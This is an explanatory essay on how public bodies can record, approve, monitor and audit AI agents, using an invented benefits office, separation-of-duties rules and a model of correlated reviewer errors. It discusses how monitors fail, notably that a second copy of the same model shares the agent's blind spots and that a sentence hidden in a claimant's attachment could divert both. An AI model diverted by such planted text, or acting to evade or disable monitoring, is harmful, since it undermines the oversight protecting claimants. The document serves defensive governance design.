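# Audit trails and the separation of monitoring from approval for AI agents in public organisations

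## Why public bodies record, approve and monitor what AI agents do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. An action is one use of a tool, such as reading a file, changing a record or sending a letter. Since 2025 several governments have let agents act inside their own systems, mostly to issue certificates, renew licences and take payments, and some plan to go much further. A public body that uses agents must be able to show afterwards what the agent did, who allowed it and who was monitoring it. It can do this through approval, monitoring, audit and the records they all depend on. Accountants and auditors developed these practices before AI, for clerks and conventional software. An agent takes far more steps than a clerk, much faster, and in an order that nobody wrote down beforehand, so it is still unclear how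 well the practices will work for agents.

### How an agent works through a request

Take an invented benefits office; it is an illustration, and so are all its numbers. A claimant writes in to report that she has started a part-time job, and the office's agent picks up the message. The core of the agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text and can do nothing else. Ordinary software around the model does the rest, in a loop:

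1. The software assembles one long text from the office's standing instructions, the claimant's message and a list of the available tools, and passes it to the model.
2. The model produces an output. Here the output is a request to use the tool that opens claim files, with the claimant's reference number filled in. Engineers call this a tool call.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result, the contents of the file, to the end of the text.
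4. The model receives the longer text and produces its next output, which may be another tool call. When an output contains no tool call, the loop ends.

Suppose the agent next queries a register of earnings, which shows a higher wage than the claimant gave. The model might then output a letter asking her for a payslip, or a calculation that uses the register's figure. No programmer wrote a rule for this choice, so the model's output determines which happens. About twenty actions after the message arrived, the agent has recalculated the award, changed the payment record and sent a letter.

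UAE Government (2026) similarly describes agentic AI as able to "decide the steps needed and use available tools" to reach a goal. Because the agent decides its steps during the run, a second run on the same message may take different steps. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), warned in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* in June 2026 that agentic AI "is nondeterministic. It can do things that you may not expect". If the model misreads the file at the third action, the misreading stays in the text and later outputs build on it. But the model can reach the payment record only through the software that runs the tools, so the office can check permissions, hold back an action and record what happened there. Software that does this job between an agent and its tools is called a gateway.

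A system that only recommends would use the same message to suggest a new award, and nothing would change for the claimant until an official had reviewed the suggestion and updated the payment record herself. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes earlier public-sector AI as software that flagged risks, summarised case files or ranked options while officials kept visible authority over the decision. An agent can change the record without an official, so an office that wants a person to decide must deliberately add a point where the agent stops for that decision.

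The distinction is less clear in practice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning system produces risk scores to support child welfare screening. Santoro counts even tools like this as delegated authority, because they shape what officials do next.

### What an official decision has to carry

When the benefits office cuts the claimant's award, it uses public power over her, and she cannot go to another office instead. Administrative law differs between countries, but it commonly sets the same few requirements for such a decision. The office needs a legal basis in a statute or regulation that allows this change on these facts. An official who holds the authority, by post or by delegation, has to answer for the decision. The claimant should get reasons and a route of appeal, often to another official first and then to a tribunal or court.

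All of this depends on a record. Benefit rates and rules change, so the office has to know which version it applied on the day. A name on a letter proves little unless the office can show that the person had the authority at the time. Reasons refer to the facts as they stood when the office decided, and if the file has changed since, nobody can tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones. An appeal may reach a tribunal months later, and its members, who had no part in the case, can judge it only from the papers.

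A human caseworker can fill the gaps in a thin file from memory for a while, but once an AI agent's run has ended, only what the software stored remains. If someone later asks the model why it used the register's figure, it will generate a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the run. FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, an opinion piece by the former FBI cyber agent and company founder Jason Truppi, proposes testing whether anyone can reconstruct how the system reached its output, what data it touched and what permissions let it do so. Truppi believes that most agencies cannot do this consistently, though he gives no count to support the claim. The test is still a good one, and a tribunal would ask much the same questions.

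### Approval, monitoring and audit

Approval is a decision, made before an action, to let it go ahead. The approver is the official with authority to approve or refuse a given class of action. In the benefits office, the agent prepares a reduction and the loop halts. The approver then reviews the proposed amount and the evidence before allowing or refusing the change.

Monitoring is the ongoing observation of agents to detect and report faults or breaches. The monitor, who may be one person or a whole unit, might notice and report that an agent has proposed three times as many award reductions as on a normal morning, but does not decide whether this claimant's award should be reduced. The monitor may also hold stop authority, which is the power to halt an agent or suspend its permissions but not to approve its actions. Peltier's advice to agencies to keep testing an agent and sampling its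 work after it goes live is about monitoring.

An auditor works outside daily operations and periodically tests whether approval, monitoring and records work. She might sample fifty of last quarter's reductions and check that someone with the right authority approved each exact change.

| | When it happens | What it decides | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action | Whether this action may go ahead | A record of who approved or refused what, and when |
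| Monitoring | While agents work and shortly after | Whether to report a fault, or to halt the agent | Alerts, fault reports, records of halts |
| Audit | At intervals, often months later | Whether approval, monitoring and records work | A report of findings, with the evidence for them |

An office that says a person "oversees" its agent could mean that the person records, approves or monitors what the agent does, and these are poor substitutes for one another. Someone who watches completed actions cannot prevent a wrong payment that has already gone out. An approver who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice that the whole morning's cases look odd. She is also badly placed to report an error she let through, which is one reason to give monitoring to someone else.

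Santoro doubts that a reviewer at the end of the chain secures much accountability. He argues that earlier choices about objectives, data and trade-offs have fixed most of what matters before an output reaches her, and that she may approve it without seeing those choices. His main example is a hypothetical city platform that steers investment, electricity prices and police patrols towards targets nobody revisits. A benefits agent has less discretion, since the law fixes most of what a claimant is due, but somebody still chose when it should trust the earnings register over the claimant, and that choice affects every case in which the two disagree. Santoro's objection is a reason to record changes to an agent's settings, and who authorised them, alongside its actions. It is a weaker reason to stop approving individual cases, because one wrong benefit reduction can leave someone unable to pay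 the rent whether or not the settings were sound.

### The audit trail and the separation of duties

*Audit trail*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects several official definitions of the term. The least demanding requires a record of who has accessed a system and what operations they performed in a given period. The most demanding requires a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events that led to a transaction, from its inception to its results. A log line showing that the agent's account changed a payment record at 10:42 would satisfy the first definition, but it would not show a tribunal which earnings figure the change was based on or whether an official had approved it.

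An AI agent's audit trail has to cover the authorisation of an action as well as the action itself. The trail is the chronological set of event records from which someone can reconstruct both. Each event record describes one action, approval, refusal, alert or change of settings.

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or system controls all the steps of a consequential transaction. For example, a clerk who can add suppliers, enter invoices, approve payments and check the monthly bank statement can invent a supplier, pay it, and be the only person in a position to notice. If a manager approves the payments and a third colleague checks the bank statement, the clerk needs accomplices or careless colleagues to commit the same fraud. The split also catches honest mistakes, because a second person checks the amount.

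Accountants treat the rule as part of internal control, the arrangements an organisation uses to keep its own work accurate and honest. *The Green Book* sets the internal control standards for US federal agencies. It is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, and its 2025 revision took effect with fiscal year 2026.

An agent with broad permissions can end up controlling every step of a transaction. If one agent can change a claimant's earnings figure, recalculate the award, release the payment and edit the log, a single fault or successful manipulation by an outsider can corrupt the whole transaction and leave a log that appears to be in order.

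### How far governments had gone by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates had set the largest target. In April 2026 it announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The government would also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopted it, which gives them a reason to hurry but not, by itself, to add approval points. The first four federal agents followed on 20 May, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026).

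On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy. According to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, the strategy keeps the 50% figure but uses the phrase "models supported by Agentic AI". A ministry could satisfy that phrase with much less autonomy than the April wording implied. The cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, an agent that should be available from March 2027 to everyone who uses federal services.

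Even the UAE government considers some of its services too risky for AI at present. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October that officials had mapped all government services and put about 30% in this category. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* quotes him as saying "we're not even looking at them". He also announced a control tower, a central service that logs the activity of every federal AI agent.

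Ukraine started earlier and smaller, opening its agent, Diia.AI, on the national services portal in September 2025 with one service, the income certificate. In *Diia.AI*, Fedorov, the responsible minister, stressed that the agent does more than answer questions and provides the service within the chat. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, more than 200,000 people had used it by March 2026 and it had delivered over 6,000 certificates. The great majority of users had therefore come for something else or left without a certificate. In May the agent became available in the mobile app, where it issues residency certificates and takes payment for traffic fines, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

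The SSA, a real benefits agency, had moved much more slowly. FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy* reported that the agency's AI inventory listed a single agentic use case in the summer of 2026, a tool to help software developers that it had not yet deployed. Vendors were already offering more. In October Google released a preview of an agentic product for government that can process pay stubs and leases, with the US health department and the state of Missouri among the early users. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) reports Google's claim that audit logging is built in. Controls seem to lag behind plans. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies were planning pilots of agents, while fewer than a third had an oversight framework and fewer than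 a third had a documented shutdown procedure.

By then, most of the transactions that agents completed for the public gave people something they wanted. The emirate of Ajman renewed a trade licence through an agent in July 2026, and Abu Dhabi's service platform renews certain licences and medical appointments automatically. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), which lists these cases, also describes a national design guide under which government bodies are to obtain the customer's consent before an agent acts. Consent can largely justify a renewal, but hardly anyone consents to a cut in benefit, so the authority for a cut has to come from the law and from an official.

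### The benefits office in numbers

The invented office is in that harder position. Its agent handles 1,000 changes of circumstances a day, such as new jobs, new addresses and children leaving home. Each case takes 20 actions, which makes 20,000 actions a day and at least as many event records, not counting the entries for approvals, refusals and alerts. Of the 1,000 cases, 200 change a payment, and 40 of those reduce or stop it.

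Those 40 are 4% of the day's cases. If each involves one change to the payment record, those changes are 40 of 20,000 actions, or one in 500. The other actions are largely file lookups, calculations and routine letters, but a few of the lookups supplied the figures used for the 40 reductions.

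## Dividing approval, monitoring and audit between different people

Accountants, auditors and computer scientists have advised for decades against letting one person approve, monitor and audit the same work. In the benefits office, this advice would rule out having one experienced official approve the 40 daily reductions, monitor the results and audit both jobs, even though she would know the cases better than three colleagues who each see a part. Most of the advice also applies to agents, except that it tends to assume that two user accounts belong to two people who think separately.

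### The inherited rules

In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, separation of privilege, borrows the rule from physical locks and recommends requiring two keys instead of one. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock, as with safe-deposit boxes in banks. Another principle, least privilege, limits each user and program to the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A designer who breaks one should look again at that part of the system.

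A payment takes several steps, though, and a lock guards only one of them. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that research on data security had favoured the secrecy that defence departments need over the integrity that businesses need, which is roughly the assurance that the books are right. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a workshop that October, sums up their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a program that can change data only in ways that keep it consistent, for instance by entering a payment and the matching debit together. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and a security officer certifies that the list separates the duties adequately. Under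 this model the benefits agent would ask for a program that recalculates the award from the recorded earnings and writes the result to the payment record, and would never type in a new figure itself.

Role-based access control turned such lists into something an office can administer. Administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "approver", and then assign people to the roles. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, defined two kinds of separation for it:

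- Static separation limits which roles a person may hold at all. The office names a set of roles and a number *n*, which must be at least two, and nobody may hold *n* or more roles from the set. If *n* is two, the roles exclude each other. A looser rule might let someone hold two of the four roles in purchasing but never three.
- Dynamic separation limits which roles a person may have active in one session. A cashier who is also qualified as a cashier supervisor may work as either, but not as both at once.

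Neither rule fully meets the benefits office's needs. Under the session rule, an official could prepare a reduction in the morning, log out, then log in as an approver after lunch and approve it. A static rule would prevent this, but it would also stop her from ever approving a colleague's cases. The office needs a rule that applies to each case separately. For example, a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared himself. To enforce this, the software must look up who took the earlier steps in the case, so the separation can be no more reliable than the event records.

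For US federal systems, the rule is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. An organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, and set access permissions to match. NIST adds that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions, and that a violation can span several systems. The second point matters more with agents. If one agent can correct earnings in the earnings register and update awards in the payment system, the administrator of each system may see nothing wrong, and only someone who checks the permissions in both will notice that the same agent can do both.

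GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the June 2024 draft of the current Green Book revision, says managers should consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the assets involved and the accounting for it. GAO expected this to reduce management override, in which a manager bypasses the controls, but acknowledged that employees can still defeat it by colluding. The final text, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), keeps a passage on segregation of duties. It also puts more weight on preventive controls, which, like approval, act before the event, so an office cannot use good monitoring to excuse weak approval.

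The Three Lines Model, published in 2020 by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, divides duties into three lines. The first line delivers the service and manages its risks. The second line provides expertise, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which is accountable to the governing body and independent of management. In the benefits office, the approver belongs to the first line and the monitor to the second. However, an organisation may blend these two lines under the model, and the only firm requirement is that the third be independent. An office could therefore follow the model with one person as both approver and monitor, so the case for separating those two duties needs another basis.

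### Why the monitor should not also be the approver

Suppose the official who approved Monday's reductions also monitors them on Tuesday. If she wrongly believes that a one-off bonus counts as regular earnings, she will accept the same incorrect wage on both days, and rereading the case will not reveal her mistake.

She also has a reason not to look too hard. Reporting that she let a wrong cut through will hurt her, while staying silent won't unless somebody else checks. Without being dishonest, she can call the case borderline or leave it until next week, when there is more time. A colleague who had no part in the approval would not be hurt by reporting the mistake, or would be hurt less if the same manager answers for both of them.

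The third reason is that an approver sees a case largely as the agent presents it, through a summary, two wage figures and a draft letter. If the claimant mentioned in her message that the job lasts only until Christmas and the summary leaves this out, anyone who works from the summary will miss it. A separate monitor helps only if she checks the claimant's message and the register, and forms a view before reading the approver's reasons.

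Separating monitoring from approval also has drawbacks. The monitor may know less benefits law than the approver and raise false alarms, and the organisation has to pay her salary. Each of them may also take less care because the other is there, which can cancel the advantage of separating the roles.

### How often both miss the same error

Suppose the approver misses 20% of bad actions and the monitor misses 30%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, then 6% of bad actions (0.2 × 0.3) get past both.

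For errors that tend to coincide, score each bad action 1 if the approver misses it and 0 if she catches it, and do the same for the monitor. The averages of the two scores are the miss rates, *p* and *q*. Their covariance is the share that both miss, minus *pq*. The correlation, *ρ*, is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Rearranged, this gives:

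P(both miss) = *pq* + *ρ* √( *p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*) )

With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 15%. If 5% of the office's 40 daily reductions are wrong, there are two wrong reductions a day, or 500 in a working year of 250 days, and the approver lets 100 of them through.

| Correlation | Share of bad actions both miss | Wrong reductions both miss in a year | Share of the approver's misses that the monitor catches |
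|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 30 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 53 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 76 | 24% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 100 | 0% |

The last row is the upper limit for these miss rates, because the approver and monitor cannot both miss more errors than the approver misses alone. At that limit, the monitor finds only errors that the approver has already found.

If the correlation between the approver's and the monitor's misses is 0.5, training the monitor to miss 20% of errors instead of 30% lowers the share that both people miss to 12%. Halving the correlation while she still misses 30%, perhaps by giving her the original documents instead of the agent's summary, lowers that share to about 11% and may well be cheaper.

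One worry is that the approver and the monitor each relax because of the other. An approver might miss 20% when she works carefully and alone, but 35% when she knows that a monitor comes after her. If their errors are independent, the pair still misses only 10.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses about 21%, slightly more than she missed alone. So adding a second check that relies on the same information as the first can leave the office worse off.

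All these rates are invented. A real office would struggle to measure its own correlation, because the errors that both people miss appear in nobody's figures. An auditor could estimate it by reworking a random sample of cases from the original evidence. The calculation also treats errors caught late the same as errors caught early, although the claimant may already have gone a month without money they were owed.

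### A duty matrix for the benefits office

The Australian Government's agentic AI addendum to its technical standard requires agencies to assign responsibilities to agents and to make a human accountable for the agents' decisions. It also requires oversight by someone who either takes part in the process or supervises it and can step in. The addendum does not specify whether the accountable human and the overseer may be the same person. An agency can settle this in writing with a duty matrix, which can also serve as the document that AC-5 requires.

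| Duty | What it involves | Who holds it | Who should not hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configure | Setting the agent's instructions, tools and permissions | System administrators, on the written authority of the head of benefits | The agent, approvers, monitors |
| Request | Preparing a change to a claim and asking for it | The agent | The official who will approve that change |
| Approve | Allowing or refusing a reduction | A benefits officer with delegated authority | The agent, administrators, monitors |
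| Execute | Making the approved change in the payment system | The gateway | The agent by any other route, monitors |
| Record | Writing an event record for each step | The gateway, into storage that a separate records team runs | The agent, approvers, those who configure the agent |
| Monitor | Observing the agent and the approvals, and reporting faults | A monitoring unit outside the benefits division | Approvers, administrators |
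| Stop | Halting the agent or suspending one of its permissions | The monitoring unit, and any approver on duty | The agent, as the only holder |
| Audit | Testing whether the other arrangements work | Internal audit | Anyone with another duty in this table |

Configuration deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. An administrator who can raise the threshold above which a reduction needs approval can remove the approval requirement from most cases without handling any of them. If he also sets the alerts, he can do this without anyone being notified. Under the matrix, he therefore has no role in monitoring and can change the configuration only with someone else's written authority.

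The gateway appears twice because it both executes and records changes. A single fault in it could let an unapproved change through and also fail to record it. The office can detect this by having the payment system keep its own list of changes, which the monitoring unit compares with the approvals each evening. If the officers approved 38 reductions and the payment system shows 40, someone has to trace the two extra reductions.

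The head of benefits is another weak point because she both authorises the settings and manages the approvers. She could authorise settings that favour speed and press the approvers to favour it too. The only safeguard against this in the table is that the monitors are outside her division.

### Why a monitor may stop an action but not release it

At eleven in the morning the monitoring unit sees 60 proposed reductions, when it normally expects about 15, and suspends the agent's permission to request more. It can do this without knowing which of the 60 are wrong. By two o'clock an administrator has found the cause, a register update that listed some wages twice. Somebody now has to decide what happens to the queued cases.

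If the monitors release the 60 cases, they are approving those benefit reductions. They would then be monitoring their own decisions and would be tempted to find nothing wrong. They also lack the legal authority to cut anyone's benefit. So the cases go back to the benefits officers, who decide each one afresh, and the head of benefits decides whether the agent may restart. If the monitors still think the fault is there, they can stop the agent again and take the disagreement to someone senior to both sides.

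A needless halt is also more likely to be noticed than a wrong release. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access unless someone has explicitly allowed it, because a mistaken refusal is soon noticed, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed in normal use. Officers and claimants complain about a needless halt within hours, but a wrong release may draw no complaint until a claimant cannot pay her rent, and perhaps not even then.

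Halting the agent can also harm claimants. If the monitors stop the whole agent for half a day, they delay 500 cases, about 80 of which would have changed a payment without reducing it, often to the claimant's advantage. Monitors who are not affected by these delays may stop the agent too readily. Letting the unit suspend only reductions, while increases and address changes continue, is a better solution than adding a power to release. The office can also set a deadline for the head of benefits to review a halt, as long as the agent does not restart automatically when the deadline passes.

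### Another person, another reporting line, another organisation

The simplest way to split two duties is to give them to two people in the same team, so that neither reviews their own work. This does less to correct mistaken beliefs they share, since they probably learned the rules from the same trainer, and almost nothing to reduce pressure from the manager who appraises them both.

A separate reporting line keeps the manager from interfering with monitoring. If the monitoring unit reports to the office's finance or risk director, the head of benefits cannot tell it to drop a finding in the week before her own targets fall due. However, monitors in another division will take longer to learn that reductions always rise in September, when seasonal jobs end and school leavers move out. They will also need formal access to case files that a colleague at the next desk could have shown them.

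Sometimes a whole organisation has an incentive to play down faults. In the UAE, ministers are assessed partly on how quickly they adopt agents, so every reporting line inside a ministry leads to someone with that incentive. A monitor in another organisation, such as the UAE's planned control tower, would be free of the ministry's incentive but still subject to the government's. National audit bodies are more independent and can criticise bluntly, but they examine the work months later and cannot monitor it day to day.

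The benefits office needs the strongest separation only for some actions. A colleague on the approver's team can monitor address changes. Benefit reductions justify a monitor with a separate reporting line, because the harm is serious and staff are under pressure to clear cases. Internal audit should report to the office's board, and an outside auditor should carry out audits at longer intervals. The office may also want two approvers for a few exceptional actions, but those actions would still need monitoring.

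### When software holds the duties

Ferraiolo and colleagues limited the word "user" to human beings, for simplicity, and noted that the concept could extend to intelligent autonomous agents. That extension is now routine, and it causes trouble because the same software can run under several names without adding any independent judgement. An office might set up a "caseworker agent" that proposes reductions, a "checking agent" that reviews them and a "payments agent" that carries them out. If all three run on one model with one set of permissions, one agent controls every step, even though the organisation chart shows separate duties.

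The Australian Government's addendum recommends an orchestration layer, which may itself be an agent, to assign roles and delegate tasks to other agents. This layer may also manage errors and monitor how the agents interact, so one system can easily end up both directing agents and monitoring them. Such coordination is useful when several agents share a task, but an orchestrating agent that does the only monitoring is checking the results of its own instructions. An office that adopts one should therefore also run a monitoring tool outside it.

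Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. They also describe principals that several individuals may use. Service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs, are often shared in this way. If five agents share one, the payment system's log records that the account changed an award, but not which agent did it or for which official. A separation rule that compares account names also will not detect that the same agent took two incompatible steps under different accounts. Each agent needs its own account, and the gateway should add the identity of the run, and of any official who started it, to each request.

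The problem is worse if an agent works under an official's personal login. The agent then requests a reduction in her name and, if her role includes approval, may also be able to approve it, in which case the record will wrongly show that she made the decision.

An agent can also give people permissions they were never assigned. One of NIST's least-privilege controls prevents chosen software from running with more privileges than the person who runs it, since that person would otherwise gain the extra privileges indirectly. For example, if a trainee in the benefits office is only allowed to read payment records but can instruct an agent that is allowed to change them, she can in practice change them too.

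The problem is hardest with monitoring tools. Suppose the office checks its agent with a second copy of the same model, instructed to look for errors. If the agent mistakes a quarterly wage for a monthly one because the payslip has an unusual layout, the copy is likely to make the same mistake. A sentence hidden in a claimant's attachment that diverts the agent also has a good chance of diverting the copy. Tests can make such a tool look better than it is. If the office plants random mistakes, the copy may catch nearly all of them, but the mistakes that matter are the ones this model tends to make, and the copy is least likely to recognise those. In terms of the formula, the tool may have a low miss rate on planted errors but a high correlation with the agent.

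For filters that inspect files moving between networks of different security levels, NIST defines an independent filter as one with a different code base and different supporting libraries. This test rules out using a second copy of the model as an independent check, but it is too weak for AI. Models from two companies may share no code and still have been trained on much of the same text, so changing supplier will probably make their errors less correlated, but the office cannot know in advance by how much. An ordinary program that recalculates each award from the stored figures shares far less with the agent. It catches arithmetic errors but not a wrongly recorded wage, which someone has to find by comparing the payslip with the register. Combining narrow checks like these helps most when they use different evidence.

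Public documents seldom show whether an agent system has an independent check. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these 63 sources, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring, but only 4 clearly showed that the validator, the component that judges whether the work is acceptable, was independent. The sample is not representative, because they chose sources rich in technical detail, and a control that a developer leaves out of its documents may still exist. A public body buying an agent therefore has good reason to ask the supplier what the checking component shares with the one that acts.

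### Can a separate unit supervise continuously?

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to dividing the duties. The researchers held semi-structured interviews with six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) and coded the answers by theme. All six officials had taken a certificate course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated.

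The officials said that data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had a dedicated unit or individual that often stood alone in the organisation and could veto a project. Project teams had to consult these units when they started a project, used a new kind of data, added a feature or moved from proof of concept to internal prototype. Oversight generally ended once a unit had given its approval. Officials often called the relationship adversarial, and some reported "self-censorship", or trimmed their projects before the compliance unit saw them. Only one official mentioned a body specifically for AI with formal authority.

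Schmitz and colleagues therefore conclude that separate units and event-triggered processes alone probably cannot guarantee continuous oversight of agents. They already consider the communication overhead between operating and governance units prohibitive, and it would multiply because agents produce events so often. They want responsibility to move towards the departments that use the agents, with central coordination.

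The objection is strong against the arrangement that the officials described, because a unit that acts only when someone submits a form will not notice problems that arise during a single morning. But the objection concerns consultation, where one unit asks another for a decision and waits. If the benefits office had to consult the monitoring unit on each of its 20,000 daily actions, its work would stop. Monitoring does not require consultation. The gateway writes each event record once, and both the benefits officers and the monitors can read it as it arrives, while their authority remains divided. The units then need to talk only when something looks wrong. If one case in 200 raises an alert, that means five conversations a day.

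Even monitors who can read every record may not understand them, because the people who know what a normal case looks like work in the benefits division. Sharing information can also lead monitors and approvers to see a case the same way again, which makes their errors correlated. The office can reduce that risk by sharing the raw records and evidence freely but letting monitors reach their own view of a sampled case before they see the approver's reasons. Open records also won't remove the fear of a veto. A team that expects a dispute may still design its agent so that difficult questions never come up.

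The alternative has its own difficulty, which Schmitz and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their interviewees complained of heavy workloads and of low digital skills outside the specialist units, and staff tended to see overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden. These same staff would take on more of the oversight. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that the technology may influence the judgement of operational workers who become overseers, and they conclude that some central oversight will probably have to remain. Officials who had worked in cross-functional steering teams, where compliance experts join the project from the start, reported smoother governance and more successful projects. Such a team seems a sensible place to get advice, but a compliance expert who helped to design the agent is badly placed to monitor it later, for the same reasons as the approver.

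Six interviews with people who chose to take a course on AI can show that these structures exist in some German agencies, but not how common they are. The officials were also describing digital projects in general, so the researchers are inferring, plausibly, that the findings apply to agents. The findings are evidence against relying on occasional paperwork to separate the roles, but they don't support letting approvers monitor themselves.

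### Offices too small to divide the work

A town with two benefits officers cannot assign eight roles to different people. *Control Activities*, a chapter for accountants, separates custody, authorisation and recording in principle but acknowledges that an organisation with two employees cannot do this properly. The standard answer is a compensating control, which reduces the same risk by other means. COSO, whose internal control framework many companies and public bodies follow, expects managers to develop such alternatives where segregation is impractical. GAO took the same position in its 2024 draft, and limited staff is the obvious case where it applies.

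Suppose the town runs the same kind of agent on 50 changes a day. At the benefits office's rates, ten would change a payment, including two that would reduce or stop one. With only two such cases a day, the officers can each approve one and monitor the one the other approved. This is the same rule as for vouchers and cheques, and its only cost is the software to enforce it. Its weakness is that two people who check each other every day can collude, or become friends and grow reluctant to report each other's mistakes.

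Three neighbouring towns could do better with a ring, in which the first monitors the second, the second monitors the third, and the third monitors the first. Nobody then reviews their own reviewer, so there is less opportunity to trade favours. The towns would need a legal basis for sharing claimants' files, which may be harder to arrange than the monitoring. A town that cannot do this might ask its treasurer to check every reduction at the end of each week against the payslips rather than the agent's summaries.

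In the draft, GAO tells managers who cannot use a preventive control to strengthen and speed up the detective ones. The weekly reading fits that advice, although a week is a long time for a claimant. More simply, the town can withhold the agent's permission to reduce payments and have one officer make those two changes a day, with the other officer approving them. The agent would still do the lookups and draft the letters, and the town would have one fewer powerful actor to monitor.

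## Choosing which actions need approval and binding the approval to the action

The benefits office lets its agent change an address without approval but requires an officer to approve a cut in benefits. The agent can also raise awards, open medical files and pass data to other agencies, and it is less clear which of these actions should need approval. Two managers deciding by instinct will probably disagree, so the office needs a written procedure for choosing. It also needs to make sure that the action the agent takes is the one the officer approved.

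### Sorting actions into four classes

The office can put every action into one of four classes:

- Forbidden: the agent has no permission to take the action, and the gateway refuses it.
- Approved one by one: the gateway holds the action until an approver decides.
- Allowed under a standing rule: an official sets conditions in advance, and the gateway lets through any action that meets them.
- Free: the gateway checks the agent's ordinary permissions and records the action.

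IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility and access to sensitive data among the factors that determine an agent's risk. A public body also has to consider the law and people's rights. The sorting could go as follows:

1. List actions by their effect, because one tool may have several. The tool that changes an award can raise it or cut it, and those belong in different classes.
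2. Check what the law allows the office to delegate. If a statute requires an official to make the decision, the agent may only prepare it, and the action needs individual approval. If the official must also hear the claimant, as she might before imposing a fraud penalty, the office forbids the action to the agent.
3. Look at the person's rights. Any action that refuses, reduces or stops something a person is entitled to needs individual approval.
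4. Ask whether the office can undo the action before it does harm. An officer can restore a payment record in a minute, but she cannot undo an eviction that followed a missed payment.
5. Set limits on money, both for each action and for the day's total, since an agent with a fault can repeat a small overpayment hundreds of times.
6. Consider the data. Reading a file changes nothing in it, but nobody can take back a disclosure.

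The office sets the class by the strictest answer. If it averaged the answers, a small sum of money could offset a serious effect on someone's rights.

| Action | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Change its own permissions or delete an event record | Forbidden | It would disable the other controls |
| Impose a fraud penalty | Forbidden | An official must hear the claimant |
| Reduce or stop an award | Approved one by one | Rights, and harm that repayment may not repair |
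| Send medical evidence to another agency | Approved one by one | Disclosure is irreversible |
| Raise an award by up to £40 a week | Standing rule | Limited money, and the office can correct it |
| Change an address that the claimant confirmed after logging in | Standing rule | A wrong address sends private letters to a stranger |
| Open the file of the claimant whose message it is handling | Free | The task requires it |
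| Calculate a draft award | Free | It changes nothing outside the run |

Opening another claimant's file would need approval, even with the same tool. The gateway has to check that the file number matches the case in hand, or the agent could use a permission meant for one file to read a thousand. The gateway should also block any action until someone has classified it. IMDA likewise recommends refusing new actions that have no approval policy.

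Dayos, a company in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way, scoring each type on the severity of a mistake, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went to the agent without an engineer's approval. Another 30% needed an engineer to sign off, and the agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes. An office under pressure could misuse the review score by treating "too hard to review" as a reason to let the agent proceed, when it is a better reason to forbid the action. Dayos also put access requests in its "fully reversible" tier, but the wrong person may read the files before an administrator withdraws access.

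### What approval costs in officers

If an officer has six productive hours a day for reviews, the number of officers needed is the number of daily reviews times the minutes each takes, divided by 360.

| What officers approve | Reviews a day | Time for each | Hours a day | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 20,000 | 30 seconds | 167 | 28 |
| Every payment change | 200 | 6 minutes | 20 | 3.3 |
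| Every reduction or stop | 40 | 12 minutes | 8 | 1.3 |

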